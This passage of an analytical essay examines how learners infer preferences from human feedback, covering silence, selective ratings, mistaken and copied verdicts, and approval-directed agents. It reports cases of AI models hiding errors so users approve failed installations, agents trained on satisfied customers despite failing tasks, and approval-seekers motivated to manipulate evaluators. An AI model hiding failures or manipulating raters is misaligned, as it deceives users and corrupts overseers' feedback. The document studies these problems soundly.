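A learner that counts only her comments will conclude that Otto displeases her more often than not. She says nothing after 98% of good drives and 90% of bad ones, so her silence raises the chance that a drive was good only from 80% to 81%.

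Now suppose Vera is a critic who never praises anything and condemns 90% of bad drives. She complains about 180 drives and says nothing about the 800 good ones and the other 20 bad ones. When she is silent, the chance that the drive was good is 800/820, or about 98%. All her comments are negative, so a learner that ignored her silence would infer that all of Otto's drives were bad.

Silence can also count against an act. If Vera praised 90% of good drives and never criticised, she would be silent about 80 good drives and 200 bad ones, so only 29% of the drives she didn't comment on would be good.

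These are ordinary Bayesian updates, so the effect of Vera's silence depends on the ratio

P(silent | good) / P(silent | bad).

The ratio is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, if Vera rarely comments, and 1/0.1, or 10, if she is the critic. It depends only on her habits, so a learner that doesn't know them can't tell how much her silence means.

### Recovering the true share of good acts

Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the term to chatbot ratings, where the quality of an answer affects whether anybody rates it. Collecting more such data doesn't remove the error, so 44% of Vera's comments would still be positive after a million drives.

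The learner can correct the error if it knows how much more likely she is to comment on a bad drive than on a good one. She comments on 10% of bad drives and 2% of good ones, a ratio of 5. Her comments contain 16 praises and 20 complaints, or 0.8 praises per complaint. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives four good drives for every bad one, which matches the true share of 80%. The learner needs only the ratio of the two comment rates, not the rates themselves or the total number of drives.

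We can't infer the true share from the verdicts without knowing the ratio, because every row of this table would produce the same 16 praises and 20 complaints in 1,000 drives.

| Share of drives that are good | Good drives she praises | Bad drives she criticises |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.7% | 40% |

The learner has two counts and three unknowns: the share of good drives and the two comment rates. For the critic, even the ratio of the two rates doesn't help, because she never praises. The learner needs the rate at which she condemns bad drives, 90%, and the total number of drives Otto made, 1,000. It can then divide her 180 complaints by 0.9 to get 200 bad drives.

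A learner that only has to rank actions may not need correction. If the ratio is the same for every kind of drive, it shifts all of a logistic model's scores equally, as the extra hearts in Meta's training data did, and the ranking stays the same. But suppose Vera likes 80% of Otto's drives near the school and 50% of his drives along the river. Near the school, she is ten times as likely to comment on a drive she dislikes as on one she likes, while by the river she is equally likely to comment on either. Only 29% of her comments about the school drives will then be positive, against 50% for the river, and the learner will wrongly rank the river drives higher.

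### Learning a trainer's habits

In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, presented a learner that takes silence into account. They called it SABL, for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. It assumes that a trainer first decides whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. If it seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The chances of silence are therefore

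- P(silent | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- P(silent | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the learner starts with even odds that an action is right. A *reward-focused* trainer, who rewards right actions and mostly ignores wrong ones, might have μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. Silence lowers the chance that the action was right to 14%. A *punishment-focused* trainer reverses the two values, so silence raises the chance to 86%. With a *balanced* trainer, for whom both values are 0.1, silence leaves the chance at 50%. A reward raises the chance to 95% with all three trainers, because the μ's cancel out.

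SABL has to be told the trainer's habits, but a second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once rewards and punishments have shown which action is right in some situations, I-SABL can check whether the trainer's silences there tended to follow right actions or wrong ones. It then scores each possible action in a situation by

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences.

The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive if this trainer's silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval.

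Loftin and colleagues tested both versions by asking people to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The rats came from 12 places, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run for each. In one study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions, while two programs that treated feedback as numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. SABL assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence, so its advantage must have come from how it interpreted rewards and punishments.

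A later study, which 26 people completed, did test silence. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. More of these participants had trained dogs, and they were more likely to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest.

The researchers also ran simulations in which the learner had to work out which of 192 tasks a trainer had in mind. The table shows the average number of steps this took. "Failed" means in most runs the learner did not find the task.

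| Trainer's habit | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

Learners that ignored silence learned slowly, and those that assumed the opposite of the trainer's actual habit usually failed to learn. If a trainer only gives rewards and the learner expects only punishments, the learner takes the silence after each mistake as approval. Interpreting silence correctly also reduced the feedback trainers had to give. I-SABL needed only about 15 rewards or punishments from the punishment-focused trainer, because it could take silence as a sign that a step was correct. However, these trainers were simulated and followed SABL's model exactly, which real people won't do.

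### Do people share a habit?

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 training sessions from the two cornfield studies. They counted 125 as reward-focused, 93 as balanced, 6 as punishment-focused, and 3 as inactive, meaning that the trainer seldom responded to anything. But the researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, where people are commonly advised to reward good behaviour and ignore bad. Among trainers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, 151 of 178 sessions with the dog were balanced and 25 were reward-focused. A learner that inferred what silence meant from one of these groups would have misread silence from the other.

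A trainer's feedback habits can also change during training. In one of the cornfield studies, about 15% of sessions changed category between the first half and the second. One participant ignored mistakes throughout, but began to reward correct responses only at random once the dog had improved. This person's silence at first meant that the dog was wrong, but later it meant very little. SABL's model cannot represent such a change. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may also give less feedback because they are tired. COACH learns nothing from silence, so it does not misinterpret it, but it also misses any information the silence contains.

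A designer might try to make silence less ambiguous by telling people how it will be interpreted. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. On average, the volunteers were silent 30% of the time. After some rounds with open-ended instructions, the researchers told half of them that the program would take silence to mean a move was acceptable, and the other half that it would take silence to mean the move could have been better. The program learned best when it interpreted silence as approval, even with the volunteers who were told the opposite.

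Those volunteers may have found it hard to give up a habit of staying silent when things are going well. But the recorded moves were better than random, and the program did better when it treated every move it had seen as good than when it treated every move as bad. Treating silence as approval would therefore have helped the program even if the silences had meant nothing. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this and say the question needs testing on other tasks.

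### How often people rate chatbots

Most people who use chatbots rarely rate the answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 regular users of Google's internal coding assistant for developers. Over nine weeks, these users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. Han and colleagues reported that hearts appear on about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot. Morandi and Viswanathan give a range of 0.5% to 5% for chatbots in commercial use, citing an earlier document that Morandi co-wrote.

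No comparable figure appears to be public for ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude over time, and warns that the people who rate are self-selected and may respond mainly to very good or very bad answers. It therefore advises against comparing rates among rated conversations with rates in Claude's general traffic.

People sometimes stay silent for reasons unrelated to whether they approve. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and asked those who never gave ratings why not. About 35% hadn't known that they could, and 27% lacked the time or interest. Only one person was dissatisfied but doubted that feedback would help. If half of Otto's passengers don't know about the buttons and the other half are critics like Vera, the chance that a drive was good given silence is 88%, not 98%. People may also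 keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking, which makes their silence even less reliable as a guide to what they think.

Users who never touch the buttons often express approval or disapproval in the conversation itself, so a learner that treats the absence of a click as the absence of a verdict misses a lot of feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* used a language model to classify sentiment in developers' follow-up messages, and found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. The model's labels matched human judgement in only 75% of the cases checked. Nam and colleagues suggest that a developer who gets a poor answer has to say what is wrong to get a better one, while a satisfied developer can simply carry on. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 454 of 1,000 conversations from one public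 collection and 485 of 1,000 from another, counting only conversations with more than one exchange.

Even people who are satisfied overall may mention only what they disliked. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) examined two surveys of software users and found that many who gave high ratings also wrote a negative comment. They probably hoped someone would fix the problem. A complaint in such a survey is good evidence of what the person wants changed, but not of dislike for the product.

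Han and colleagues treated silence as disapproval. In the training data for their reward model, they labelled a message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. But users had to press and hold a message to leave a heart, and they did so mostly in certain kinds of conversation, such as friendly chats with the bot and requests for recommendations. A correct answer to a dry question would seldom get one. The model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly to being refused. The researchers tried to filter out such examples, with little success, and relied on a separate safety score to offset the problem.

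### Correcting for selective feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether statistical methods could recover the true share of good answers from selective ratings. Nobody knows the true share for a chatbot in use, so they started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which the language model GPT-4 had scored other models' answers from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as good, which made 62.5% of the answers good, and sorted the prompts into 18 topics. They hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. Satisfied users left a rating 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave one, by a factor that varied by topic up to a set maximum.

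The table shows the errors of three estimates, in percentage points. The plain average is the share of ratings that were positive. The topic-weighted average weights each topic by its share of all answers instead of its share of ratings. The last estimate also uses outside information about how often people respond.

| Maximum factor | Plain average | Topic-weighted average | With outside information |
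|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the results show 2.5 to 43, so the 25 is probably missing a decimal point. The method with outside information was off by 4 to 13 points. With the maximum factor at 10, the four models without this information were off by 22 to 33 points, and one of them overestimated the share of good answers at 85%. They failed because the data supply only two counts for three unknowns within each topic, which is also why Vera's 36 comments are ambiguous.

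The outside information Morandi and Viswanathan gave the model was that satisfied users respond roughly 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are roughly 2.5 times as likely to respond, with a wide margin around each figure. They gave it no information about quality. When they repeated the simulation 50 times with the maximum factor at 10, the model's 95% interval contained the true value every time. But the intervals were typically 40 points wide, and in 45 of the 50 runs the model's best estimate was too low.

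The test also favoured the model, because the simulated response rates of satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12%, and the midpoint of that range, 7%, was the rate given to the model. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the model corrected for a bias that did not exist and did worse than the plain average. These results show that accurate knowledge of people's habits can correct an estimate, but they don't show how a company would get that knowledge.

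Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating how often people praise good answers and criticise bad ones from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down that a company already has, assuming that about half of all answers are good. In Vera's case, this method only returns the initial assumption. She praises 1.6% of all drives and criticises 2%. If half of the drives were good, she would be praising 3.2% of the good ones and criticising 4% of the bad ones, a ratio of 1.25. Multiplying the odds among her comments, 0.8, by 1.25 gives odds of 1, so the corrected share of good drives is 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan deny that their procedure is circular, because they use the figures only as the centres of wide ranges. The wide ranges do make the model suitably uncertain, but in this example the centre of its estimate would still come from the assumption.

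A more reliable solution is for the learner to pick 50 of Otto's drives at random and ask Vera about each one. If she said that 40 were good, the learner could be fairly confident that the true share of good drives was between about 67% and 89%, without knowing anything about her commenting habits. It could also compare her answers with the comments she had volunteered, work out that she criticises about five times as readily as she praises, and use that ratio to interpret her later comments for as long as her habits stayed the same. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a similar check against a small set of answers that people have judged.

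People do give feedback when asked. *Reading Between the Lines* attributes the scarcity of ratings to users' reluctance to interrupt their work, but in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), where giving feedback was part of the study, participants submitted 96 pieces of feedback from 111 conversations. They had agreed to take part, so ordinary customers would probably respond less often. If those who declined to answer were also the least satisfied, the learner would face the same problem of interpreting silence, but in far fewer cases.

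## Sincere but mistaken verdicts

Vera can answer all of the learner's questions sincerely and still be wrong about what Otto did. The fourth premise of the argument rules this out by assuming that she understood the act and its effects. A sincere verdict is *mistaken* if Vera would have given a different one had she fully understood both, or if she entered the wrong one by accident. Some mistakes average out as the learner collects more verdicts, but others make it more confident in a false conclusion.

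### Slips, false beliefs and missing facts

Suppose Vera wants children to be safe, so she would approve of the detour and disapprove of the school road if she knew all the facts. Otto takes each road 100 times.

*Random error* has no consistent direction. If Vera presses the wrong button one time in five, the learner records about 80 approvals of the detour and 20 of the school road. It still ranks the roads correctly, and its confidence in the ranking grows with more drives. The errors make her preference look weaker than it is, but a learner can correct for this if it is given her error rate.

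*Systematic error* pushes Vera's verdicts in the same direction each time. She may wrongly believe that the detour runs past a playground with no fence. She then disapproves of most detours, and the learner infers that she prefers the school road. Another ten thousand drives would make the learner almost certain of this, because the false belief affects every verdict. If the learner accounted for her false belief, it could treat the same disapproval as good evidence that she cares about children.

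With *missing information*, Vera reasons correctly from too few facts. If she waits at Otto's destination and sees only his arrival time, she will give the same verdict on a safe trip and a dangerous one that took just as long. The learner will infer that she doesn't mind danger, however many arrivals she judges.

### Learning from someone who is usually right

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), derived a formula for verdicts that contain random errors. They assume that each verdict, "right" or "wrong", matches the evaluator's real view of the action with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" verdicts on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the action is best with probability

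C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ].

This is Bayesian updating from even odds. The chance of n approvals and m disapprovals is proportional to Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ if the detour is best, and to (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ if it isn't. Each disapproval cancels one approval, so for a given C the updated odds depend only on the difference between n and m.

Suppose Otto is choosing between two roads and C is 0.8. After one net approval, the detour is the better road with probability 0.8. After two, the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Twelve approvals and ten disapprovals also give 0.94. If C were 0.5, Vera's verdicts would be no more accurate than coin flips, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

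With more than two actions, Griffith and colleagues assume that the evaluator has a single best action in mind. Each action's weight is C raised to its own Δ, times (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δs. If Otto has three roads and only the detour has received verdicts, two net approvals give the detour a weight of 0.64 and the other roads 0.04 each, so the detour is best with probability 0.89. The formula treats approval as a sign that an action is correct, so the learner can use it to infer which road Vera values most, but not by how much.

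Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A program learned from the games' points and from a simulated teacher, and combined the two by multiplying the probabilities each gave to an action. When the teacher judged every move but was right only 55% of the time, the program learned about as fast as it did from points alone. Three other methods, which converted the feedback into rewards, did worse than points alone in Pac-Man.

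The program also has to estimate C, the probability that the teacher's verdict is right. With a teacher who was right 80% of the time, a program that assumed 55% gained almost nothing from the feedback, while one that assumed 100% learned faster than one that used the correct figure. The researchers warn that this advantage won't hold in general, especially when feedback is rare. A learner that sets C at 1 treats a single mistaken approval as proof that the action was right.

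The simulated teacher made only random errors. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that noise can make the learner record something other than what the person meant. Zhang and colleagues report that the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues later validated the approach with human trainers. But if Vera wrongly believes that the detour passes a playground, her chance of giving the right verdict on it is below one half. After only five disapprovals, a learner that still assumes her chance of being right is 0.8 will put the chance that the detour is the better road at 0.1%.

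### When one approval copies another

The formula also assumes that each verdict is a separate judgement. Suppose two passengers who want the same things both approve of the detour. If they judged separately, the detour is the better of the two roads with probability 0.94. If the second passenger copied the first, the probability stays at 0.8, and more copied approvals would not raise it. If there is an even chance that the second passenger copied, the probability is 0.86.

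Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested how far people follow one another's votes. For five months they gave fake upvotes or downvotes to some comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had received a fake upvote, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Since the researchers chose the comments at random, the fake upvotes were unrelated to the comments' quality.

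Fake downvotes, by contrast, attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two roughly cancelled out. Upvotes attracted further upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT or general news.

The fake upvotes could have changed people's opinions, or they could have drawn in people who would have upvoted anyway (selective expression). Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that they attracted different kinds of voters, and concludes that changed opinions explain at least part of the effect. People who thought better of a comment because of its high score may have upvoted it sincerely.

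A later experiment on Reddit only partly confirmed these results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added random votes to about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments and checked their scores four days later.

| Random vote | Final score of posts | Final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 11% higher | No clear increase |
| Downvote | 5% lower | 37% lower |

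Nobody seems to have corrected the downvotes in the Reddit experiment. However, Reddit shows high-scoring items to more people, so a single vote changes how many people see a comment as well as its displayed score. The site in the first experiment did not rank comments by score, so that experiment is better evidence about copying. Glenski and Weninger also cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own, so asking users probably won't show a learner who is copying.

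More ratings will sometimes wash out social influence. In a mathematical model by Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, each person sees the average rating so far, x, and gives a rating of

λx + (1 − λ)r,

where r is the rating the person would have given alone and λ is how strongly the average influences them. Kontalexi and colleagues show that the long-run average is correct if λ is unrelated to r. Early errors then fade, even if some people are much more easily influenced than others.

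The average stays wrong if λ and r are related. Suppose half of Otto's passengers would rate a drive 1 and the other half 0, so the true average is 0.5. Satisfied passengers mostly trust their own opinion (λ = 0.2), while dissatisfied ones mostly follow the average (λ = 0.8). The displayed average settles where new ratings no longer change it:

x = ½(0.2x + 0.8) + ½(0.8x).

The solution is x = 0.8. A million passengers would produce a very precise estimate of 0.8, and a learner would greatly overestimate the drive's popularity. The distortion can also differ between drives, so the learner may rank them in the wrong order. Kontalexi and colleagues didn't test the model on people.

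The simplest precaution is to collect each person's verdict before showing them anyone else's. If that is impossible, the learner should record what each person saw before judging. Some methods, such as the one in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025), try to remove the effects of earlier votes and page position after the votes are collected. A designer probably can't measure these effects with simulated people. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), twelve AI-simulated readers upvoted a comment whether it started with an upvote, a downvote or neither, although the underlying model contained the information that an initial upvote should increase later ones.

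### Approving of how things look

Even an evaluator with no one to copy can approve of a failure she cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what happened. Its main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the installation worked or the assistant hid a failure.

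Lang and colleagues assume that such a person judges an act by its average value over everything that might have happened. For a single verdict, the logistic formula becomes

P(approve) = σ(β × [Σ B(s | o) × r(s) − b]).

Here o is what the evaluator observed, and B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s having happened. The sum runs over all possibilities s, r(s) is what s would be worth to her, and b is her baseline.

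Suppose a working installation is worth 3 to the user, a failed one is worth −2, and no installation (her baseline) is worth 0. When the log shows no errors, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so a clean log is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2 to her. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the learner models her as having seen everything.

| What happened | What the user saw | True utility | Chance of approval | Utility the learner infers |
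|---|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | Clean log | 3 | 0.88 | 2 |
| It failed and the error appeared | Error message | −2 | 0.12 | −2 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | Clean log | −2 | 0.88 | 2 |

The learner values the hidden failure as highly as a success, although the user would hate it if she knew. It also slightly undervalues the success, because she can't be sure that the installation worked. Lang and colleagues call the first mistake an *overestimation error* (here 4) and the second an *underestimation error* (here 1). More approvals only reinforce the wrong values. These values also make hiding an error seem worth 4 more than showing it, which gives an assistant trained on them a reason to cause mistaken approvals.

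If the installation works in 80% of the cases where the log is clean, the user in this example has exactly the right average opinion of clean logs, so she isn't being careless. Lang and colleagues similarly argue that an ideal evaluator who knows exactly how the actor behaves would give feedback that is correct on average, even without seeing anything. But if the assistant starts hiding more failures and the user doesn't notice, she will keep approving at the same rate.

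Given what the user believes, a learner can sometimes infer what she wants from her verdicts. In the example, 0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of failure) = 2. Her reactions to visible errors show that failure is worth −2. If a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, success must be worth (2 + 0.4) / 0.8 = 3, which is the correct value.

This stops working if the assistant hides every error. The learner then has one equation with two unknowns. Success could be worth 3 and failure −2, or both could be worth 2, and the user would give the same verdicts either way. Lang and colleagues prove that in some cases, knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover the utility function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. In other cases, so much about the function remains uncertain that a system could do arbitrarily badly.

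The learner also needs to find out what the evaluator believes, because misjudging those beliefs distorts the utility it infers. If the learner in the example assumed the user was 95% sure that a clean log meant success, it would estimate the value of success at about 2.2 instead of 3. Lang continued this line of work with Forré in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025).

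*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how often approval can follow a failure that the approver can't see. Small language models worked as customer service agents for simulated customers, and each night they trained on the conversations in which the customer had seemed satisfied. The customers could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had done the job. Only 20% of the conversations chosen for training had ended in success. In one failure, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and said that everything was perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the task.

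Before any training, customers of the simulated shop clearly approved after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones, so their approval was good evidence of success. Customers of the simulated airline clearly approved after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones. A learner that starts with a 50% chance of success should lower it to 17% when an airline customer clearly approves. One possible reason is that the correct response to some airline requests was to refuse them, and people seldom thank an agent for a refusal.

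Over 30 days of training on customers' reactions, the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4% on test tasks. Mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline, because the model still fell to 13% when it trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, where the models trained on true successes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions at 2%.

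In Kongsilp's experiments with a simulated online shop, customers could see what the agent had bought, but the learner made a different error by counting "thank you so much for trying" as approval of the result. With a better program for interpreting reactions, the share of polite complaints and farewells that the learner misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The same program interpreted the airline customers' reactions correctly, but that didn't help, because those customers didn't know that the agent had failed.

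### Are complaints in conversation too noisy to use?

A written complaint can contain more information than a thumbs-down, but researchers disagree about whether AI systems can learn much from it. In 2025, Liu, Zhang and Choi asked a language model to redo its answers, sometimes with the user's follow-up feedback and sometimes from scratch. A reward model scored the answers written from scratch higher, and the researchers argued that the feedback was noisy and hard to learn from.

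Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring is at fault. They used an AI model to plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and to write feedback on each error. They then asked a large and a small language model to improve the answers. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

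| What the feedback contained | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86% | 49% |
| Only that something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs-down. Bare disapproval helped, but it helped the small model only about a third as much as a full explanation did.

They also tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Including the complaint raised the share of cases in which the large model fixed the problem from 70% to 89%, and the small model's share from 26% to 53%.

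The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these figures suggest. An AI judge decided whether each new answer had fixed the problem, and the researchers checked samples of its decisions by hand. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. The judge also counted an answer as fixed if it did what the user had asked, which favored a model that had read the complaint, even when the user was mistaken. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that doing what the feedback asks may not solve the problem, and treat the measure as an approximation.

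Their criticism of AI judges is better supported. They took the planted errors that the large model had fixed only with feedback, and asked an AI judge to compare the corrected answer with the uncorrected one. It chose the corrected answer only 55% of the time. On the real complaints, it chose the answer that fixed the problem in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Judges seemed to favour changes in style over substance, and did worse on problems they couldn't fix themselves.

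This could explain the earlier result, but Liu and colleagues used a reward model instead of this kind of judge, so the new experiments don't test their scoring directly. The experiments with planted errors show that accurate feedback helps and that AI judges can miss the improvement. They can't measure how often real users are right, because the researchers made sure the feedback on planted errors was accurate.

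Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed complaints that reflected one user's tastes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. They sorted the complaints with an AI model, which kept only 48% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. This filtering makes sense for improving a chatbot in general, but a system meant to infer one user's values should keep that user's request for a vegan recipe.

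### Correcting many verdicts with a few reliable ones

A learner can measure people's mistakes if it has some verdicts that it knows to be right. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of such "clean" verdicts to correct a much larger set of noisy ones. They work with two error rates. μ is the chance that a response which deserves approval gets disapproval, and ν is the chance that a response which deserves disapproval gets approval. The share of responses that deserve approval is then

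(observed share of approvals − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose experts re-examine some installations and find that users had approved of 95% of the ones that worked and 75% of the ones that didn't. Then μ is 0.05 and ν is 0.75. If users approve of 89% of a new batch, the corrected share that worked is (0.89 − 0.75) / 0.20, or 70%. A disapproval from these users is stronger evidence than an approval, because they seldom disapprove of an installation that worked.

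People make more mistakes about some responses than others, so CleanRM estimates both error rates separately for each response. It trains a small neural network to predict them, adjusting it until the corrected verdicts resemble the clean ones given on similar responses. It then trains a reward model with a loss that allows for the estimated errors. Pan and colleagues prove that this loss equals, on average, the loss on error-free verdicts if the estimated rates are correct.

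They tested the method on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training verdicts clean and flipping some of the rest at random, with a probability that depended on the response. The table shows how much of the variation in the true verdicts each reward model explained. A negative figure means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
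|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

On HelpSteer, the figure fell from 0.34 to 0.10 when the researchers used a single error rate for all responses. CleanRM's lead depends partly on which measure is used, since several competing methods had a smaller average absolute error on each dataset.

The researchers created the noise themselves, so the tests don't show how well the method handles the mistakes people actually make. The "clean" verdicts were the datasets' original labels, which in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4 and can also be wrong. If the experts who supply the clean verdicts share the users' false beliefs, the correction will preserve those beliefs.

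The method also requires μ + ν to be less than 1, which isn't true for the user who sees only a clean log. She approves 88% of the time whether or not the installation worked, so μ is 0.12 and ν is 0.88. This makes the denominator in Pan and colleagues' formula zero, so the formula can't recover anything from her verdicts. The learner has to let her open the program and see whether it runs before asking for her verdict.

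## When the learner seeks approval

So far, Otto has driven as he pleased while the learner collected Vera's verdicts. Suppose instead that the learner drives the car and adjusts its driving to her remarks. The argument's fifth premise is that the learner did not produce the verdict by influencing the evaluator, but a learner that gains from approval has a reason to influence the evaluator.

The car can treat each "good" as evidence, work out what Vera probably wants, and choose the road with the highest expected utility. Or it can make approval the goal and do whatever is most likely to get a "good". Both methods usually lead to the same road, because people mostly approve of what they want. They differ when the car can get a "good" more easily by manipulating Vera than by driving well.

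### The case for making approval the goal

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop RLHF, argued in *Approval directed agents* (2014) that designers should consider deliberately making approval the goal. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent acts on its prediction, so the overseer doesn't have to give the rating, and one person could oversee many agents at once.

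Christiano mainly compares the approval-directed agent with a goal-directed agent, which pursues outcomes according to some utility function. If that function is wrong, a capable goal-directed agent has a motive to hide the problem from its users. Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to fail more gently. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly, and somebody will notice. When something unforeseen happens, the agent does what the overseer would approve of, which may be to stop and ask.

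Approval-directed agents can still infer what people want. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano imagines an agent that has to earn the approval of aliens. It could watch how they behave, work out what they value, and help them get it. But it would treat the inferred utility function as an approximation and depart from it whenever it expected the aliens to object. Similarly, a car that had learned that Vera likes quiet roads would not take her down a farm track at midnight if it expected her to protest.

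The agent's choice also depends on how the overseer rates actions. Christiano describes an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, a crude rating like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the ratings instead reflect utilities, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for staying put and −1,000 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of −9.01, so the agent stays put.

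### Two objections and Christiano's replies

One objection is that such an agent's decisions can never be better than its overseer's judgement. Christiano accepts that the agent takes an action only when it looks good to both agent and overseer, and that this is a drawback. A chess program, for example, should play good moves, not moves that its overseer thinks are good. He replies that the overseer's judgement can be much better than it first appears. Because the rating is hypothetical, the agent can predict what the overseer would say after long thought, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. The overseer could also rate small steps, such as which lines of play the chess program examines, and billions of sensible steps could add up to far better chess than the overseer could play. People could also use one approval-directed agent to help them judge a more capable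 successor.

This reply requires the agent to predict judgements that nobody ever makes. The agent's data would be ratings that people give in seconds or minutes. To infer from these what the same people would say after a week of research, the agent needs an observation model, with all the usual assumptions. Christiano himself says that help from other agents is enough only if the person and the assistant together can evaluate what the new agent does.

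The other objection is that an agent can manipulate approval. An overseer may rate some actions highly only because they misunderstand them, and an agent that maximises approval might search for those actions. Christiano replies that the agent's internal steps could be approval-directed too. Searching for a way to fool Vera is a step she would not approve of, so the agent would never begin the search. He also describes a simpler agent that learns from example ratings, and argues that it would not try to manipulate them. But he concedes that its choices depend partly on predictions of its own behaviour, because what the overseer says later depends on what the agent does now.

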